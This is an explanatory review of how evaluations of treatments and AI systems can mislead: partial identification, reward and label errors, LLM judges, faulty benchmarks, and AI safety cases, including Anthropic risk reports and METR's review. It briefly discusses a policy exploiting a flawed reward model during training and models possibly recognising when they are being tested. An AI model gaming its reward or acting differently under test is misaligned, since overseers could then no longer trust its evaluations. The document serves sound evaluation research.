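In the last row, the older rule withholds the policy from 8 per cent of people although the whole estimated range is positive. Any mixture of the two rules is also optimal, so there are infinitely many optimal rules. Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend the new rule because, among a broad class of optimal rules, it splits the population over the smallest range of estimates. Governments may find such splits hard to justify because they treat similar people differently. Both rules also ignore the second country, although it is almost as similar as the first and has a more precise estimate.

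Splitting is unnecessary when the possible difference between countries is small compared with the noise, here less than about 1.25 standard errors. The unique best rule is then to adopt the policy if a weighted average of the estimates is positive. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (Yata, 2023) had derived an exact minimax-regret rule for a wide class of such problems and applied it to a school-building programme in Burkina Faso. The education ministry had scored 293 villages and chosen the highest-ranking ones, so comparing villages just above and below the cut-off shows the effect only near it.

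Yata asked whether to build schools in the highest-scoring fifth of the villages that had not received one. Limiting how fast average enrolment could change with a village's score gave a range for the effect of building there. For every plausible limit, the decision rule's recommendation was not to build, because the benefits would not cover the cost.

### Whether wide ranges are useful

The statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed worst-case calculations for surveys with missing answers in 1954. Cochran later decided that the resulting errors were too large to be useful, and many researchers still object to ranges for that reason. Manski replies that a wide range is itself a result, because it shows how little we can conclude from the data without disputed assumptions. Researchers who disagree about those assumptions can still agree on the range. Manski blames the preference for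 single figures partly on incentives, since journals reward strong findings and the public wants simple recommendations.

Several dozen groups run climate models, and there is no agreed way to rank them, so researchers usually combine the projections into one. The squared error of an average projection is never larger than the models' average squared error, but this is true of any set of projections and doesn't show that the average is accurate. If one model is 2 degrees too low and another is 4 too high, their average is only 1 degree off, but if both are 3 degrees too high, so is the average. Manski and two co-authors instead treat every credible model as possibly correct and choose a climate policy by minimax regret.

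The reply to Cochran is strongest for missing outcomes, where the evaluator can use the width of the range to decide what to do next. Tracing ten of the 20 unknown cases would halve the range, while adding thousands of new cases with the same rate of follow-up would not narrow it. The reply is weaker for treatment effects, because a range that always includes zero can never show that a programme works. A useful range for an effect needs a further assumption, such as a limit on $\bar M$ or on the influence of unrecorded information, and that assumption can also be false. If the matching assumption holds for the invented trainees, the effect is 1,000 dollars, but an evaluator who sets $\bar M$ at 1 reports a range of 2,500 to 3,500 dollars. The limit should therefore come from knowledge of the programme, because an evaluator who chooses it to get a narrow range is again relying on an unchecked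 assumption.

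## When the reward or the labels may be wrong

The methods described so far assume that the recorded outcomes are correct, for example that trainees earned what the records show and that patients recorded as cured were cured. AI evaluations often lack such a record, so a person or another model must judge whether an answer was helpful or harmful. The evaluator then analyses these judgements as if they were facts.

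Reward misspecification is a gap between the score a system is trained or judged on and what its evaluators care about. For example, a shop might reward clicks when it wants purchases. Label quality is how closely judgements by people or models match the facts they are meant to record.

Random errors, like those of a stopwatch that reads slightly high or low by chance, average out to zero. Systematic errors favour some kinds of case, as when raters prefer longer answers regardless of quality. Some questions, such as whether a comment is rude, have no single right label because reasonable people disagree.

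### An error that every estimator shares

Write $r$ for the true reward and $e$ for the error in recording it, so that the log contains $r+e$. Suppose the logging probabilities are known and the logging policy sometimes took every action the target policy would take. Inverse propensity scoring then has the average

$$E\!\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,(r+e)\right]=V(\pi)+E_\pi[e]$$

where $E_\pi[e]$ is the average error over the target policy's choices. The weights apply to the errors as well as the rewards.

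In the direct method, a well-fitted reward model predicts the average of $r+e$ for each context and action, so averaging its predictions over the target policy's choices also gives $V(\pi)+E_\pi[e]$. The doubly robust estimator averages the prediction $\hat r$ over the target policy's choices, then adds a weighted average of $r+e-\hat r$. The two prediction terms cancel on average however accurate the model is, which again leaves $V(\pi)+E_\pi[e]$. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) proves this cancellation for policies that rank items.

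If the errors are random, they only add noise, because $E_\pi[e]$ is zero. If every policy has the same average error, the estimates are wrong but still rank the policies correctly. The ranking can be wrong when the errors favour one policy. In this invented example, the second policy gives a long answer half the time, and raters score long answers 0.20 too high.

| Policy | True value | Average error | What all three estimators converge to |
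|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.65 |

The evaluator picks the worse policy whichever estimator is used, and the agreement between estimators makes that choice look reliable. Neither more data nor a rule for selecting the estimator would help, because both rely on the same recorded rewards. The evaluator needs knowledge from outside the data about how large the reward errors can be. For example, if no policy's average error could exceed 0.02 in either direction, an estimated lead of more than 0.04 would show which policy is better.

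### Rewards that look good offline

A reward can be correlated with the true outcome across people and still favour the wrong action. Suppose a shop sends message A to 100 customers and message B to another 100. After A, 30 customers open the app the same day, and 20 of them later buy something. After B, 50 open it and 10 of them buy. Opening the app predicts buying, but a system that maximises openings will send B, which leads to half as many purchases as A.

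*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) simulates this problem. The recorded reward was the true outcome plus noise and a bias that was largest for the worst action. Its rank correlation with the true outcome was +0.77 across individual records but −1 across the averages for each action. The policy with the highest recorded reward chose the worst action and did 50 per cent worse than choosing at random. When the bias favoured the best action instead, the correlation across individual records was almost the same, at +0.80, but the policy with the highest recorded reward chose the best action.

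Lee and colleagues recommend checking the correlation between action averages before using a reward, but this check can fail. In a test on public data about forest types, they used a classifier's confidence as the reward and gave rare types extra weight in training, a routine adjustment. At a medium setting, the resulting policy was 27 per cent less accurate than always guessing the best single type, yet the correlation was still +0.21. It became clearly negative only at stronger settings. They therefore treat a negative correlation as a reason to stop and a positive one only as permission to run a live test.

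Language models add a further difficulty because training changes which answers are scored. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers usually rate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy may be misleading when the benchmark's answers differ substantially from those the language model produces in training.

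For example, suppose a reward model misranks only pairs containing one unusual kind of answer, which appears in 1 per cent of benchmark pairs. Its benchmark accuracy is at least 99 per cent. But if it gives those answers the highest reward, training pushes the language model to produce little else. The average error $E_\pi[e]$ then grows during training, and the recorded reward rises with it.

*R-Align* (2026) reports such a case with two models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that scored similarly on three reward-model benchmarks. The researchers used each to train the same smaller language model under the same conditions, and the recorded reward rose steadily in both runs. On separate tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, the language model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Similar benchmark scores therefore don't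 guarantee similar training results, though we can't tell from one pair of models how often this happens.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its scores were a good guide when the reward model only has to pick the best of several finished answers. It describes a good score as necessary but not sufficient for RLHF, because the result also depends on the training set-up.

### From flagged cases to true failures

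Safety evaluators often want to know how frequently a system fails. Suppose a judge, human or automated, reads a large number of outputs and flags a share $q$ as failures. It misses a share $m$ of the true failures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the acceptable outputs. If the true failure rate is $p$, then

$$q=p\,(1-m)+(1-p)\,f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{q-f}{1-m-f}$$

provided that $m+f$ is less than 1. The table gives the true failure rate when the judge flags 2 per cent of outputs.

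| Miss rate $m$ | No false alarms | False alarms on 1% of acceptable outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 20% | 11.1% |

The same flagged rate can therefore result from failure rates that differ by a factor of 20. Flagging more outputs does not narrow this range, because the evaluator can learn $m$ and $f$ only from cases whose true status is known.

When failures are rare, a judge's careless errors inflate the measured failure rate, even if the judge is equally likely to mislabel a failure and an acceptable output. For example, if 2 per cent of outputs are failures and the judge mislabels 5 per cent of each kind, the judge flags 6.8 per cent of outputs as failures. Acceptable outputs far outnumber failures, so there are more false alarms than misses.

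A comparison between two systems can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the judge misses 10 per cent of the first system's failures and 80 per cent of the second's, because the second's are subtler. If the true failure rates are 2 and 6 per cent, the flagged rates will be 1.8 and 1.2 per cent, and the second system will look more reliable although it fails more often.

### Errors in benchmark answers

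Benchmarks compare a system's answers with an answer key or run tests on its code. Recent audits have found many errors in these keys and tests. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) examined two benchmarks for turning questions into database queries. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions in many fields, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined a collection of difficult images. OpenAI audited two coding benchmarks in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

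| Benchmark | What the auditors reviewed | Share faulty | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD Mini-Dev | 498 database questions | 52.8% | Jin and Zhu |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | 121 database questions | 62.8% | Jin and Zhu |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 99 physics questions | 16% | *The Answer Is Not the Argument* |
| ImageNet-Hard | A sample of images | 41% | *Hard or Mislabeled?* |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 problems that one model often failed | 59.4% | OpenAI |
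| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 suspect tasks out of 731 | 27.4% or 34.1% of all tasks | OpenAI |

These shares are not directly comparable, because the auditors chose items differently and counted different faults. The 138 coding problems were ones that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Even if the other 362 problems in SWE-bench Verified had no faults, about 16 per cent of the benchmark would be faulty.

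A benchmark built from items that models get wrong tends to collect mislabelled ones. Suppose 2 per cent of the labels in a large image collection are wrong, and a good model disagrees with all of those and with 3 per cent of the correct ones. If a benchmark keeps only the images where the model disagrees with the label, about 40 per cent of its labels are wrong. On ImageNet-Hard, between 42 and 48 per cent of the errors of the five most accurate models were on images flagged as mislabelled.

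For SWE-Bench Pro, an automated filter flagged the 286 suspect tasks. In one review, AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and in another, software engineers judged 249 broken. Neither review examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any broken tasks among those would raise both figures. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, estimated that 15 to 24 per cent of tasks were unsolvable. Unlike OpenAI's figures, that estimate does not appear to include tasks whose tests let incomplete solutions pass.

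Faulty items can raise or lower a score. In the coding benchmarks, some tests reject correct solutions because they require a function name the task doesn't state, while others accept incomplete solutions because they don't check all the required behavior. OpenAI also found that models had seen some SWE-bench Verified problems or their solutions in training, which inflates scores. If a benchmark measures a dangerous ability, tests that reject correct solutions make the system look safer than it is.

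*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The reviewers accepted 668 unchanged and revised 1,143, some of them only in the worked solution. They could not settle the other 689. Models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the problem or answer had changed. AI models helped check the answers, so some corrections may favour answers that models tend to give.

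The seven models with full published scores kept the same order, apart from two that had been tied. Corrections to the database questions had a much larger effect on rankings. Jin and Zhu corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 systems. One rose from seventh place to first as its score went from 62 to 81 per cent, and some moved nine places. The rank correlation between the original and corrected results was only 0.32. A hundred questions are too few to determine the exact order of 16 systems, but both rankings used the same questions, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the shifts.

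### Judging the judges when people disagree

Developers increasingly use a language model as a judge. To validate it, they usually collect several human ratings per item, combine them into one label, and measure how often the judge agrees with that label. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make the judge look better than people. Combining ratings removes some of their noise, so the judge has an easier task if it is compared with the combined label while each person is compared with another person's noisy rating.

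They therefore compared each person with the median of the other raters on three software tasks, in which people had rated summaries of code, descriptions of code changes and the readability of code. For the descriptions, six people used a scale from 0 to 4, and their ratings differed by at least two points on nearly half the items. The best judge from each original study agreed less with the combined ratings than a typical person did. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently improve on the older judges.

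Some judges still seemed to beat people on the most disputed items, partly because of how researchers select those items. Suppose three raters are equally reliable, and a researcher picks items on which two of them disagree sharply. This selects items on which those two made unusually large errors, while the third rater's errors are ordinary, so the third looks more reliable. He et al. put a person in the third role and reproduced GPT-4-turbo's apparent advantage in judging the content of disputed code summaries.

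A deeper problem arises when more than one rating is reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the single option that a rater must choose from all the options that the rater would accept. For example, everyone who answers "not toxic" in one group might reject "toxic", while many who give that answer in another group would accept either. The two groups can still make identical choices, and collecting more forced choices would not reveal the difference.

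They tested five models as judges of toxic comments. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of raters would accept that label. They used a constant $\beta$ for the unknown probability that a rater who had not chosen "toxic" would also have accepted it. The table shows how often two of the judges made the same decision as the raters.

| $\beta$ | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
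| 0 | 61% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 42% | 100% |

Which judge is better depends on $\beta$, which cannot be determined from the ratings. Mistral Small's results would make sense if it labeled almost every comment toxic, since more comments count as toxic as $\beta$ rises.

Evaluators can avoid this problem by asking raters to mark every option they find reasonable. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine models. Judges selected using ratings that forced raters to pick one option performed up to 31 per cent worse than judges selected using the fuller ratings.

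In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, careless human ratings affected the choice between judges less than forcing raters to pick one answer did, because the carelessness affected the standard for every judge in the same way. Carelessness mattered more for estimating how common toxic comments are, because that estimate involves no comparison between judges that would cancel the error.

### Combining a few human labels with many automated ones

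Human labels are expensive and automated ones are cheap, so evaluators often have a small sample with both and a large one with only the automated labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes two ways to combine them. One estimates the judge's error rates from the small sample and puts them into the misclassification formula. The other is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which corrects the judge's average error directly:

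$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat Y_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-\hat Y_i)$$

Here $\hat Y$ is the judge's label, $Y$ is the human label, $N$ is the size of the large sample and $n$ is the size of the small one. The formula has the same structure as the doubly robust estimator, with a prediction followed by a correction.

Suppose people label 500 random outputs and find 20 failures. The judge flagged ten of those failures and no other outputs in the sample. It also flags 2 per cent of a very large sample. The human labels alone give a failure rate of 4 per cent, plus or minus 1.7 points. PPI also gives $2+10/500\times100=4$ per cent, but with a margin of about 1.2 points. The misclassification formula gives 4 per cent too, but its range is about 2.8 to 7.1 per cent because the miss rate is estimated from only 20 failures.

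A weak judge can make PPI less precise than human labels alone. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's choices with about 55,000 human choices between chatbot answers and found 68 per cent agreement. If there were no ties and each chatbot won half the time in both sets of labels, the formula above would increase the variance of the estimated win rate by about 27 per cent. PPI++, an extension, gives the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative. At this level of agreement, the best weight would cut the variance by about 13 per cent, equivalent to collecting about 16 per cent more human labels. The researchers instead trained a classifier to find comparisons where the judge was likely to agree with people.

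Most versions of PPI also assume that the choice of items to label does not depend on earlier results, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). An evaluator who looks for the judge's mistakes and labels more items like them will overestimate the judge's average error unless the method accounts for this, as newer versions do.

PPI corrects the judge's labels to match the human labels, even when those are wrong. If the human raters in the example recognise only half of all failures, PPI gives a precise estimate of 4 per cent when the true failure rate is 8 per cent. Guerdan and colleagues raise a related concern that using forced-choice ratings in PPI treats one human rating per item as correct.

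### What partial checks can establish

**Expert relabelling** can put an upper bound on the rate of missed failures. If experts check 300 random outputs that the judge did not flag and find no failures, the failure rate among unflagged outputs is below 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If the judge flagged 2 per cent of all outputs and was right each time, the total failure rate is then at most about 3 per cent. To rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000 among unflagged outputs, experts would need to check about 30,000 of them and find no failures.

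The calculation requires a random sample and experts who recognise failures when they see them. Three software engineers had independently reviewed each problem before it entered SWE-bench Verified, yet OpenAI later found serious faults in at least 82 of the 500. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each problem in that audit and another team confirm any fault.

Two separate reviews can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. An earlier team had found 161 errors in BIRD Mini-Dev. Jin and Zhu's automated reviewer, with people confirming its findings, found 228, including 138 of the earlier 161. If the two reviews were independent, the second found 138/161 of all errors, which implies a total of 266. The full audit ended with 263. The agreement is encouraging, but reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors, and when they do, the estimated total is too low.

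**Planted cases** measure error rates directly. If an evaluator inserts 100 known failures and the judge flags 90 of them, the estimated miss rate is 10 per cent. A flagged rate of 2 per cent then implies a true failure rate of 2.2 per cent, if there are no false alarms. This estimate assumes that real failures are as easy to spot as planted ones. If the judge actually misses 90 per cent of real failures, the true rate is 20 per cent.

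Testing a checker on answers known to be correct shows whether it introduces errors. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) tested an automated checker that could revise a system's answers. The checker repaired three of 12 wrong answers, but in a control group it revised 19 of 58 correct answers and made 11 of them wrong. Most of the system's answers were already correct, so using the checker on all of them would probably have done more harm than good.

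**Later outcomes** can reveal errors in both the reward and the judge. A case study by Lee and colleagues at the online marketplace Thumbtack compared about five versions of a phone notification. The reward was a same-day signal used to predict whether a customer would eventually make a purchase or take a similar step. It favoured the versions with the worst outcomes after 30 days. The correlation between each version's average reward and average outcome was about −0.8, though five versions are too few for a firm conclusion. In a later deployment, a one-day reward would again have promoted versions that ranked in the middle or near the bottom after 25 days, but the versions differed so little that their order was uncertain. The researchers did not run the most direct test, which would assign customers at random to systems trained on different rewards.

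This check assumes that the later outcome is what the evaluator cares about, that it arrives in time to affect the decision, and that someone records it for every relevant case. The last assumption fails in Guerdan and colleagues' comparison of doctors and an algorithm, where a patient's disease status is known only if someone ordered a test. It also fails for an AI system that blocks harmful requests, because nobody finds out what would have happened if the system had allowed a request it blocked.

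## What safety cases say about the assumptions behind evaluations

A developer deciding whether to release an AI system cannot wait for later outcomes, so it has to rely on tests whose assumptions it can only partly check. Engineers in other hazardous industries face similar decisions, and many of them write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

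### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the safety case to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. British regulations from 1992 require safety cases for offshore energy installations, and carmakers, hospitals and the armed forces also use them.

A safety case starts with a claim, which an argument breaks down into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a published template on cyberattacks. Its main claim is that releasing an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The argument divides this into the claims that the system would not make conventional attackers more effective, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. The evidence includes test results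 and plans for monitoring the system after release.

A defeater is a reason a safety case's argument could fail, for example that the developer would notice a new kind of attack too late. When a defeater targets a claim, the method Barrett and colleagues use treats that claim, and every claim that depends on it, as unsupported until someone refutes the defeater. Inconclusive evidence therefore counts against the developer, whereas in an ordinary pre-test the assumption would pass.

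### What an inability argument has to assume

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, group arguments by the reason they give for thinking a system safe. Apart from control arguments, which rely on restrictions around the system, they describe three groups:

- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause one but reliably behaves as intended.
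- **Deference:** AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the system safe.

They expect developers to begin with inability and to need the other arguments as systems become more capable.

Trustworthiness arguments can fail when harmful inputs are too rare to appear in testing. Suppose one request in ten million triggers a dangerous failure. A test with 100,000 requests has about a 1 per cent chance of including one, but a service that handles 100 million requests a month would receive about ten.

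Inability arguments usually rely on proxy tasks, which are safer or simpler stand-ins for the dangerous activity. Clymer and colleagues list the assumptions these arguments need. Testers must have found the strategies that could cause harm, and each strategy must require success at a proxy task. The system must fail these tasks even after fine-tuning (further training on examples), and fine-tuning must reliably bring out any ability it has. The system must also remain incapable while in use. The testers must be about as good as real attackers at finding strategies, which Clymer and colleagues consider hard to justify because attackers can combine a model with other software in ways nobody has tried.

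Failing a proxy task can support a claim of inability only if the dangerous activity requires that task. A system that cannot write attack code might still break into a company by persuading an employee to reveal a password. If a system passes a proxy task, the developer can no longer use that task to argue that the system is safe, but the pass does not show that the system is dangerous.

### Declaring and justifying each assumption

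In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to list the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one. Developers would publish the list where this is safe, and outside experts would review it. Barnett and Thiergart name three assumptions behind tests of existing models and judge how far a developer could justify them.

| Assumption | For misuse by people | For harm by a system acting on its own |
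|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm | Perhaps justifiable with help from experts | Much harder, because the system may notice routes that people miss |
| A system that fails the proxy tasks would fail the dangerous one | Potentially justifiable with expert knowledge | Unclear how to justify |
| The tests bring out the system's abilities | Perhaps justifiable if evaluators have better access than the public | Unclear how to justify |

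To forecast the dangerous abilities of future models, a developer looks for precursors, which are abilities expected to appear first. Such forecasts need seven assumptions. Three are the ones in the table, applied to future threats and precursors. The other four are that dangerous abilities cannot appear without the precursors, that the gap between the two is large enough for evaluators to react, that evaluators track everything that makes models more capable, and that their forecasts are accurate. Of these four, Barnett and Thiergart thought only the tracking might be feasible. They saw no way to predict whether there would be a gap or how large it would be, and no track record to support the forecasts.

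They would still have developers run the tests, which can reveal dangers. But they would require developers to justify the assumptions before using the results to argue that a system is safe, and they would halt development if the justifications were inadequate. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as an equivalence test does. Reviewers would have to decide what counts as adequate justification for assumptions that no data can confirm.

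The proposal addresses the assumptions of each evaluation but does not explain how to choose between two evaluations whose results conflict. If neither is adequately justified, development stops. If both seem adequately justified, the list of assumptions at least shows where to look for the cause of the conflict.

### How confident a safety case can make anyone

Barrett and colleagues ask how to express confidence in a claim as a probability. Suppose the claim holds if all $n$ components of its argument hold, and component $i$ has probability $p_i$. If the components are independent, the probability of the claim is the product

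$$P(\text{claim})=p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_n$$

A more cautious method adds up the doubts:

$$P(\text{claim})\ \ge\ 1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the second formula holds without it.

They applied both to one part of the cyber template, which argues that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. This part has seven components, including the reasons the evidence supports each smaller claim. The table shows how confidence in the components affects confidence in the whole.

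| Confidence in each component | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | at least 30% |
| 95% | 70% | at least 65% |
| 99% | 93% | at least 93% |
| 99.3% | 95% | at least 95% |

To be 95 per cent confident in this one part, a developer would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in every component. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely hard to achieve, and a full safety case has many more components.

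To estimate the component probabilities, Barrett and colleagues suggest a version of the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting expert estimates, with language models as the experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but models trained on similar text could all make the same mistake. The researchers found it challenging to put numbers on confidence at all, though they think trying to do so improves a safety case.

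They also suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might raise confidence. How much this helps depends on what the arguments share. Suppose a developer has three arguments, each with an 80 per cent chance of being sound. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.8 per cent. But if the only doubt about each is whether the testers brought out the model's full ability, the chance that all three fail is 20 per cent, because they fail together.

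Developers cannot test a system for kinds of attack that nobody has imagined, so the cyber template relies on monitoring after release. But monitoring may be too slow, and developers would need to know how much harm the unknown attacks could do to judge that risk. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, so that society can cope with such attacks.

### Objections from safety engineering

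Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Their main objection is that safety cases for AI mostly argue, just before release, that tests have found nothing dangerous, whereas engineers develop a safety case from the start of design until they retire the system. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash during testing.

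They also object that the cyber template offers evidence for its claim about new kinds of attack but no argument connecting the two. That argument matters for the choice of method because it is where a developer would have to explain why a test result supports the claim. Without it, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision already made.

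AI researchers often justify safety cases by citing their use in other industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this record is relevant only if AI developers also adopt the methods behind it, such as logs of known hazards and a named person who accepts the remaining risk. The criticism is fair, but those methods do not show what a test of an AI system measures. Car and aircraft makers can also follow standards that specify how much assurance a given level of risk requires, and Barrett and colleagues note that no such standard exists for the most capable AI systems.

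*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a "Validity Case", which comes closer to addressing how to choose a method. Assessors would ask whether what they are measuring is clearly defined, whether the measurements support the claim, and which assumptions rule out other interpretations of the results. They would also have to justify how much evidence they require, given how severe and reversible an error would be and what alternatives exist. Under the proposal, people can sometimes be justified in acting without settling on one explanation. For example, a high score might mean either that a model is dangerous or that the test is too easy. If extra safeguards would impose little burden, a developer can add them without knowing which is true.

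### What Anthropic reports about its tests

Anthropic publishes regular risk reports that cover all its models. The August edition, *Risk Report* (2026), presents its argument about misaligned models as numbered claims. One of them, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is close to the first assumption on Barnett and Thiergart's list. In a section on limitations, Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

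Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the higher one if it could "functionally substitute" for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower threshold, as a precaution, but concluded that it had not reached the higher one.

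The evidence on the higher threshold was mixed. On an RNA design task, the model matched the best of 57 human participants drawn from the top of the US job market in the field. In an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, biologists worked with AI specialists and the model, and graders could not reliably tell general biologists' plans from those of plant disease specialists. But red teamers, experts who probed the model for dangerous abilities, found that it rarely produced new ideas, judged strategy poorly and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic based its conclusion on these weaknesses.

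The card describes several problems with the tests. Anthropic plans to drop a test on evading the checks of companies that sell DNA, because it doubts that high scores mean the designs would work. The automatic grading can also reject valid approaches and accept designs that would fail. Most red teamers used an earlier version of the model without its usual safeguards, which may have exaggerated some of the weaknesses. Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence. Expert ratings also varied, with two chemistry experts comparing the model's help to that of a knowledgeable specialist and a third rating it zero.

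Anthropic calls the automated tests "necessary but not sufficient", because they are limited in time and may not reflect real research, and it uses red teaming to fill the gap. It may omit trials with human participants for models that do not advance the state of the art, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. These reasons explain why Anthropic adds or omits a method, but the biological part of the card does not estimate how often red teamers or automated tests would be wrong, so readers cannot tell how much weight to give each when their results disagree.

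Convenience also influences the choice. The research group Epoch AI found that question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40 per cent of the biological risk tests in Anthropic's model cards, 50 per cent in OpenAI's and 80 per cent in Google DeepMind's. These shares may have changed since. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks are the only tests whose results are easy to compare across developers and over time. Easy comparison makes them useful for tracking progress but is not evidence that they measure the risk.

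### What an outside reviewer could see and publish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's automated tests in this area had become too easy, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The problem with the tests explains why Anthropic stopped relying on them, but it doesn't show that a survey was a good replacement.

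METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objects mainly to the wording of the answer options in the survey. The key question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50 per cent, so all 16 employees could have chosen it while believing the chance was 49 per cent.

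Five employees gave a higher answer at first, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. Following up on only the worrying answers can bias a survey, because corrections can then only make the model look less capable. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of these conversations. An earlier version of the review, which METR (2026) published on 8 May, also objected that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

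METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR based its agreement on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. It recommended a larger survey with more neutral wording and finer answer options, and suggested tracking other signs of faster progress, such as improvements in algorithmic efficiency. METR showed why one method was weak, but like Anthropic, it did not fully argue for choosing one method over another.

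For the review, METR saw the survey questions, some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring and an internal review of the report. Anthropic could redact sensitive information and, because the process was a pilot, veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Anthropic's card for its next model, Mythos 5.2, includes a METR report on the model's capabilities.

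### Novices in a real laboratory

The choice of method can matter a great deal in biology. The Virology Capabilities Test asks difficult questions, many with images, about laboratory work with viruses. Experts score 22 per cent on average, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent. That score rules out an argument that the model is safe because it lacks the knowledge, but it does not show whether a novice with the model could do the work.

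Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work, using 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. All participants first received four hours of training in using AI. Over eight weeks they worked alone, without instruction, on five tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

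The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (69 per cent compared with 55 per cent), but this difference was also not quite significant. People with AI got further on average, and their completion rate was higher at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

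These results do not rule out a large effect of AI in either direction. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but there were so few successes that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A developer who cited the trial as proof of safety would make the same mistake as an evaluator who treats a weak pre-test as proof of parallel trends.

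After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate uses more data than the main comparison, but it depends on how the model relates the tasks to one another.

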